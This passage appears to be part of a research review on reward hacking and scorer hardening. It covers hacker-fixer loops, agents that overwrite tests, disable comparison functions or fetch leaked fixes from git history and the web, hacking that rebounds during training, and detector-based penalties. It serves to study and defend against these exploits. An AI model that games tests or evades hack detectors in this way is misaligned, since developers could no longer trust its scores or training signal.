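| 15 rounds, hacker can't read the code | 93.8% | 25.8% | 15.7% | 91.2% |
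| 15 rounds, no separate container | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |

In their text, Zeng and colleagues compare the loop with the single repair without gates and report a 9.4-point advantage in source-aware success. The single repair with gates is a closer match because the loop also had gates, and the loop's advantage over it is 20.2 points. The single repair without gates was harder to attack than the one with gates, but it also rejected many more honest solutions.

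Some of the loop's advantage may come from its larger budget, since it cost about six times as much per task as the single repair. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison less clear. But after two rounds, the loop already gave better protection than the single repair with gates, even though the fixer had seen far fewer attacks on most tasks. This suggests the order of attacks and repairs matters as well as the amount of computing.

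The Astropy task shows why. The hacker first replaced the tests, then disabled the NumPy function that the new tests relied on, and then overwrote the comparison function the fixer wrote to replace it.

In further attacks, the hacker invented answers for the particular test cases, skipped tests, or ended the test program early. In response, the fixer made the scorer check correctness independently and confirm that every test had run. Each patch gave the hacker a new target. The comparison function, for example, did not exist in the original version, so attacks on that version could not have shown that it was vulnerable.

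The single repair of the same task also added protected tests, but it kept the NumPy comparison that agents could disable. Opus 5 succeeded in all three source-aware attacks on that scorer and in none of three on the scorer from the full loop. Three failures are weak evidence that the full-loop scorer had no remaining exploit, but the difference between the two scorers is clear, and the NumPy comparison is the obvious cause.

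### What source access and separation contributed

In a loop whose hacker couldn't see the scorer's code, the hacker soon stopped being useful. Opus 5's blind success rate fell from 30.1% to 26.8% in the first two rounds and was still 25.8% after 15. That loop cost 54 cents per task, less than the full loop, presumably because its hacker ran out of exploits earlier. The full loop's advantage was even larger against attackers who could see the scorer's code, who succeeded 63.1% of the time instead of 91.2%.

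The June experiments had similar results, with one exception. On Terminal-Bench, a loop whose hacker couldn't read the code still reduced Gemini's blind success from 42.3% to 22.3%, but it raised hinted success from 51.6% to 56.2%. After a judge removed honest passes, the rise was larger, from 42.9% to 50.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the fixer never defended the scorer's programs because this hacker never tried to replace them, and that the fixer's patches added more shell code for such attacks to exploit.

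Separation made the largest difference against known exploits. After 15 rounds of patching with a shared container, 82.0% of hinted attacks worked, compared with 18.3% after separation and no patching. Patching the consequences of a shared container one at a time was inefficient against blind attacks. Their success rate fell in every measured interval, but after 15 rounds it was 33.3%, still above the 30.1% immediately after separation.

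A developer should therefore separate the scorer before starting the loop. The loop's rounds can then address weak tests and code that the scorer has to run, neither of which separation fixes. Zeng and colleagues let the fixer revise the output list, which the earlier comparison with a fixed list showed was also important.

### Secure against blind attackers only

The gap between blind and source-aware attackers is widest on KernelBench. After the loop, blind success rates were between 0% and 1.9%, while source-aware rates were between 44% and 81%. Every source-aware attacker model beat at least 40 of the 53 tasks. Blind success was already 3.1% or lower after separation and external timing, so the rounds of patching could hardly lower it further.

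GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each failed in all of their blind attempts to exploit the final scorers. With 159 planned attempts per model, the 95% upper bound on each model's average success rate is about 2%. The final scorers may therefore be secure enough for an evaluation that keeps the scoring code secret and gives an agent only a few attempts.

The source-aware results show that exploits remain, and an agent that can't read the code might still find one, especially during a long training run. For example, the CPU exploit on task 048 presumably came from an attacker that had read the code, since Opus 5's blind and hinted attacks had all failed on the final scorers. But an agent could try moving work to the CPU without reading the code.

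In June, Zhong and colleagues reached 0% on KernelBench against blind and hinted attackers, and the October scorers came close to 0% against the same kinds of attacker. Only the October evaluation included strong attackers that could read the code. The two projects produced different scorers, so the 44% to 81% can't simply be applied to the June version, but its 0% is no reason to expect that it would have done better against strong attackers.

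### Replication and adoption

No independent group appears to have replicated any of these results or published a detailed criticism of them. All six researchers who wrote the June paper are among the eight who wrote the October paper, so the second paper isn't outside confirmation of the first. However, the October team used different models in the loop and more attackers, so the improvement doesn't depend on a single model family.

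The October comparisons were also limited to 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that, as Zeng and colleagues point out, GPT-5.6 Luna could both solve and hack. The loop needs a solver that can do the task to check reliably whether a patch blocks legitimate solutions. This requirement excludes the hardest tasks, which are the most useful for comparing the strongest models.

Zeng and colleagues say that the official Terminal-Bench repository has adopted an earlier version of the loop to audit its tasks for exploits. An audit needs the hacker but not necessarily the fixer, so the adoption doesn't show that the maintainers accept the fixer's patches. It also isn't an entirely independent endorsement, because Bercovich, who worked on both papers, co-wrote the Terminal-Bench paper.

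The maintainers also use other methods. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* describes how they narrowed 6,627 candidate tasks to a small suite with a difficulty filter, an automated audit and a human audit, then hardened the remaining tasks. Under the *Leaderboard Integrity Update*, anyone who submits results must supply the full record of every passing run, and a reward hack scores zero. According to Terminal-Bench, tasks in version 3.0 have version numbers, so the maintainers can re-score or repeat the affected runs after a fix.

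Ordinary maintenance also finds faults that a hacker-fixer loop isn't designed to find. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) describes an audit that used automated checks and an LLM judge and led to the 28 revised tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. After the fixes, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, although their ranking hardly changed. Many of the defects had evidently made honest attempts fail. A hacker has no reason to report a scorer that is too strict, and if the scorer is so strict that the solver can't pass, the loop excludes the task before the first round.

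## Patching a scorer while a model trains against it

The attackers in the hacker-fixer loop had already been trained. Their skill stayed the same from one version of the scorer to the next, so a lower success rate meant a better scorer. When a model is still training, it changes along with the scorer. Training makes the actions in highly rewarded runs more likely, so the hack rate depends on how long the model has trained as well as on the scorer's flaws. A patch also changes what the model learns next, because it determines which attempts still earn a reward.

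### How a rare exploit takes over

In a made-up example, one run in 10,000 uses an exploit, and each training step multiplies the odds of using it by 1.1. The exploit reaches half of all runs after 97 steps. If a patch at the start makes the exploit ten times rarer but doesn't eliminate it, reaching half of all runs takes 121 steps, only 24 more.

Training can't reinforce an exploit until it first appears. At 256 runs per step, an exploit that occurs in one run in 10,000 first appears after about 39 steps on average, and one that occurs in one run in 100,000 after about 390. Training may end before then if it is short. But Reflection AI generated over 100 million runs to train its model Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. At that scale, an exploit that succeeded once in a million runs would be rewarded about 100 times.

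How strongly training reinforces an exploit depends on how many other responses to the same problem pass. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each problem and measures how far each reward is from the group's average, in standard deviations. If every response either passes or fails, a pass has a weight of √((1 − q)/q), where q is the share of the group that passed. A single exploit among 16 responses has a weight of 3.9 if the other 15 fail, but only 0.9 if eight of them solve the problem legitimately. Exploits should therefore spread fastest on problems that the model can't solve.

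EleutherAI, a research group, measured how rare exploits became common during training. It used supervised fine-tuning (training on examples) instead of reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20b on coding exploits, then tested the model on other kinds of exploit, with a hint in each problem. The rate of successful exploits rose from 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 61% at the last. Many early exploits looked accidental. The model's reasoning contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 35 of 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, compared with 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44. A detector that relies on stated intent could therefore miss exploits while they are still rare.

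### Hacking that stopped and came back

The hack rate can also fall during training and then rise again. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though the researchers never prompted them to.

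Training went through three phases:

1. **Failed hacking (steps 0 to 10).** Many responses replaced the tests with new ones, but the models' own solutions failed those too.
2. **Honest attempts (steps 10 to 25).** The models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. **Successful hacking (from about step 25).** The models went back to rewriting the tests, but now replaced them with code that reported success without checking anything. This soon dominated training.

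The pattern appeared with both models in all five repeats of the training, each with a different random seed. An evaluator who checked only at step 20 would have seen hacking fail and then decline, and could have wrongly concluded that the scorer was safe.

Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because honest work earned too little reward. When they replaced the hard problems with easy ones, Phi kept solving problems honestly and never went back to hacking, while Llama solved fewer of them and did go back. They also limited the number of correct solutions counted in each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. Hacking generally returned sooner when the limit was lower, as expected from the GRPO weights.

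This gives developers another reason to protect the honest solve rate when they patch a scorer. If a patch rejects honest solutions, the model is rewarded less often for solving tasks honestly, which could strengthen the training pressure toward any remaining exploit.

### Poolside's leaked answers

Poolside, which develops coding models, encountered successive exploits in its own work. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a Laguna M.1 training run whose score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 20 points over a weekend, to roughly 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump in the same way, which made the team suspicious.

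The task images still contained the project's later git history, including the official fixes, and the agent had searched it for the answers. Poolside removed that history. When the team reviewed more runs, it found agents trying to get the original project and its fix from GitHub. Blocking GitHub worked fairly well for this family of benchmarks, but it was awkward because the setup and scoring scripts needed the site and agents had legitimate reasons to read other projects' code there. Agents also searched package registries, web archives and other sites, though not every attempt succeeded.

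The case shows how much a single leak can inflate a score during training, and that closing the leak doesn't stop a model from looking for answers elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what the model learned from the patches, because the post doesn't describe retraining the model after each fix. The same model may have been prone to use all of these routes from the start.

Restricting a model's access to answers can lower its score by less than the amount of copying suggests. Jain, of the coding company Cursor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it passed, which account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score. But after Cursor sealed the git history and restricted internet access, the score fell by only 14 points, to 73.0%. If the restrictions worked, the model could solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix. The score of Cursor's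 own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar fixes, hiding the old history and blocking GitHub, but warns that they may not be comprehensive. Adams and colleagues argue that no benchmark design can prevent such leaks while agents have network access. Poolside therefore also told the model not to copy solutions, which reduced hacking in early tests but didn't end it. It is also building LLM judges, which so far check only for known kinds of hack.

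### Repair, penalise or discard

A developer who can't close an exploit can instead detect hacked runs and either lower their reward or leave them out of training. Wu and Tang used pairs of sentences to find a direction in the model's internal activations that represents taking a shortcut, then reduced the reward of responses that scored above average on it. They also trained models with protected tests, so their results can be used to compare penalizing hacked runs with closing the exploit.

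| Model | Training | Hack rate | LeetCode problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Tests open to overwriting | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| | Open, with penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| | Tests protected | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tests open to overwriting | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| | Open, with penalty | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| | Tests protected | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The hack rate is measured when the trained model can overwrite the tests, and the solve rate when it can't. Repair did better on both measures, but the penalty still prevented most of the hacking and recovered much of the lost coding skill. Anyone reproducing the penalty should check the code, because the paper describes taking the shortcut score from the end of the prompt, where the score would be the same for every response to a problem.

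The size of the penalty matters because a detector misses some hacks. Suppose a detector catches a share d of hacks, and a caught hack earns c points. With Wu and Tang's rewards, hacking earns dc + 3.5(1 − d) on average. An honest attempt that compiles and has probability p of passing earns 0.5 + 3p on average. If a caught hack earns the same 0.5 as an honest failure, hacking earns more whenever the detector's miss rate, 1 − d, is greater than p. On a problem that the model can never solve, hacking would then earn more unless the detector caught every hack.

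Making a caught hack score lower than an honest failure changes this. With a detector that catches 90% of hacks, hacking earns 0.8 on average if c is 0.5, but −0.1 if c is −0.5. This may explain why Phi's hack rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when Wu and Tang doubled their penalty. By their formula, a successful hack with a shortcut score one standard deviation above average earned 0.94 points under the weaker penalty, which is more than an honest failure earned, and −1.6 under the stronger one.

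Wu and Tang adapted their setup from a public benchmark of training interventions that compares penalties with discarding. In the benchmark's experiments, Qwen3-4B trained for 200 steps on 992 LeetCode problems, with three seeds per method. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. Without any intervention, it discovered the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps and eventually hacked in 79% of responses to test problems. A model trained with the loophole closed hacked in almost none.

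The researchers tested several detectors. One compared each response with the true test results, so it made no errors unless they added some deliberately. Another was a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations. The third was Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. The table shows the hack rates after training, or the number of runs in which hacking emerged.

| Detector | Flagged runs penalised | Flagged runs discarded |
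|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% | 0.9% |
| Probe, about 80% accurate during penalty training | 0% | Broke out in 1 of 3 runs |
| LLM judge, about 50% accurate on hacks | No run above 20% | Broke out in 2 of 3 runs |

Penalties probably worked better because they make hacking less likely, whereas the model learns nothing from a discarded run. Discarding also shrinks the batch, so any hacks the detector misses have more influence on the update. Even with the perfect detector, the model increasingly overwrote the tests in responses that were already correct, because the detector didn't flag those. A developer who discards hacks should therefore consider discarding these attempts as well.

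A detector's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether hacking would break out. Penalties based on the 80% accurate probe stopped it in every run. But with the perfect detector degraded to 90% accuracy, hacking broke out in one of the three penalised runs, which brought the average hacking rate to 15%. In that run, hacks earned an average of 0.8 points and wrong answers 0.5, as in the calculation above. The judge was wrong about half the time but caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks, so most of its errors were false alarms.

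False alarms make it harder for the model to learn to code. At equal detector accuracy, models trained by penalizing flagged attempts had a solve rate about 2.3 percentage points lower than models trained by discarding them. With the perfect detector, both methods produced models that coded better than those trained with the loophole closed, and the researchers could not explain why.

Some models may have learned to exploit the detector. In the runs where hacking emerged, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training, but there were too few runs to establish the cause. A detector that affects the reward is part of the scorer, so developers have to test it like the rest of the scorer.

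Developers should therefore repair the scorer where they can and use penalties for exploits they can't close, such as searching the web for a published fix. The evidence favoring penalties over discarding is only suggestive, because each method was run with three seeds. The evidence for repair is stronger, but it comes from an exploit that the researchers could remove completely, and many real patches still leave some way to exploit the scorer.

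### Beam's combination of checks

Large training runs combine these methods. For Beam's software tasks, Reflection AI used both a separate scoring environment and a judge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes how the developers looked for faults that are hard to see in a single run.

They examined groups of runs for three warning signs: failed submissions, different scores for nearly identical code changes, and suspicious passes. If no run in a group succeeded, a judge investigated whether the task was too hard, badly specified or broken. If any run succeeded, another judge checked whether the solutions had exploited a gap in the tests, or whether the hidden tests made unreasonable assumptions. Different scores for nearly identical changes are especially useful evidence because they suggest a fault in the scorer, whether or not anyone was trying to cheat.

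The developers also removed tasks when they observed new hacks in a training run. This shrank the pool, but it was probably often quicker than repairing each scorer. They had kept nearly one million of several million candidate tasks, so losing some mattered less than it would for a benchmark with 89 tasks.

Before training, an agent listed what each software task required, without seeing the hidden tests. It then checked whether the tests covered every requirement and tried to pass them with incomplete or incorrect code. This resembles the attack step of the hacker-fixer loop, but the developers rejected tasks that failed validation instead of patching them repeatedly.

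Reflection AI also selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. This should help against hacking, because a model that sometimes succeeds honestly has less to gain from an exploit. Task difficulty matters here because Beam's judge gave detected hacks zero reward instead of a negative one. If an honest failure also earns zero, hacking earns more reward on average than an honest attempt whenever the judge's miss rate is higher than the model's chance of solving the task. These measures are sensible, but the report's description of them includes no hack rates, so it doesn't show how well each one worked.

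### Training against a learned reward model

A learned reward model has no line of code to fix, so repairing it usually means retraining it on examples of the exploit. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of repair with a detector trained against an attacker.

Their method has two stages. In the first, a model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model, while a classifier called the Auditor learns to recognise its exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker also gets a higher reward for escaping detection. The Auditor keeps training on old exploits that were hard for it to recognise, so that it doesn't get worse at recognising them.

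In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new model with the reward

R′ = R × A^γ

R is the original reward, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how severely a low A reduces the reward. Among high-scoring answers, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ at 2, an answer with an A of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with an A of 0.21 keeps about 4%. The formula assumes that rewards are positive, because multiplying a suspicious answer's negative reward by a small number would raise it.

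These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Code gaming" means hard-coding answers or manipulating tests.

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score | Code gaming | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained once on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
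| Original reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Here the detector did better than the repair. Beigi and colleagues argue that a model can eventually get around a one-time repair, while the Auditor acts throughout training. But the Auditor is frozen in the second stage, so neither it nor the retrained reward model can learn about new exploits. The Auditor's advantage may instead come from training against a changing attacker in the first stage, or from its access to the activations. The researchers would need to retrain the reward model over several rounds to tell these explanations apart.

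The remaining code gaming rate of 18.4% is nearly five times the rate before reinforcement learning, so the method did not eliminate the problem. Exploits also spread between tasks. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it got no reward for sycophancy. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length were much worse at detecting code gaming, so developers should train and test an Auditor on each kind of task they use.

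### Testing convergence by retraining

A developer can test directly what a model learns from a patched scorer by going back to the checkpoint from before the hacked training, training again on the patched scorer, and measuring whether hacking returns. Continuing to train the hacked model tests something different, because that model has already learned to look for exploits. This is a useful extra test if the developer plans to keep using that model.

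A retraining test needs the following:

1. **A comparison.** Train from the same checkpoint on the original scorer and on the patched one, with the same tasks and settings. If hacking doesn't appear even with the original scorer, the test can't show that the patch helped.
2. **Enough time.** Train well past the point where hacking took over on the original scorer. In CHERRL, the environment with planted biases, one exploit only started to spread at step 478.
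3. **An independent measure of quality.** Score the runs with something that had no influence on training or on the patches. A rising reward without a rise in this measure suggests hacking.
4. **Several seeds.** Report each run separately, because hacking tends either to stay rare or to take over, and an average hides this.
5. **A fresh start after each patch.** If hacking returns, patch the scorer and retrain from the original checkpoint again, with new seeds.

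For the third requirement, *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of scorers for robots, recommends scoring runs with both the training scorer and a panel of scorers that the model has never trained against. It also warns that a one-time correction stops working after further training, because the model's behaviour moves towards cases where the scorer is wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened scorers on a task that has an exact scorer. The exact scorer also scores every run, so the researchers can measure at each step how far the reward has moved from the exact score. Few practical tasks have an exact scorer, but this design is well suited to testing a patching method before using it elsewhere.

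The number of seeds limits what the test can prove. If hacking stays rare in all three runs, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an outbreak is still 63%. With five runs it is 45%, and getting it below 20% takes 14 runs. One run of the Qwen3-4B benchmark took about 12 GPU-hours, so 14 runs on each of two scorers would take about 340 GPU-hours. Most developers cannot run a full-scale test. Beam's reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on 10,500 GPUs, which is about seven million GPU-hours if all of them ran throughout. Developers will usually have to test with a smaller model or a shorter run, either of which may miss an exploit that would appear in the full training.

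The runs with protected tests, both in Wu and Tang's study and in the benchmark they adapted, are a simple version of this test, in which the researchers completely removed a single known flaw. A scorer that has gone through many rounds of patching is a harder case, because it may contain leftover exploits and new ones that the patches introduced. Zeng and colleagues leave training on their hardened scorers to future work, and nobody else seems to have published such a test. SETA would be a good place to start, since its patched scorers still have many known weaknesses and developers could use its automatically generated tasks for training.
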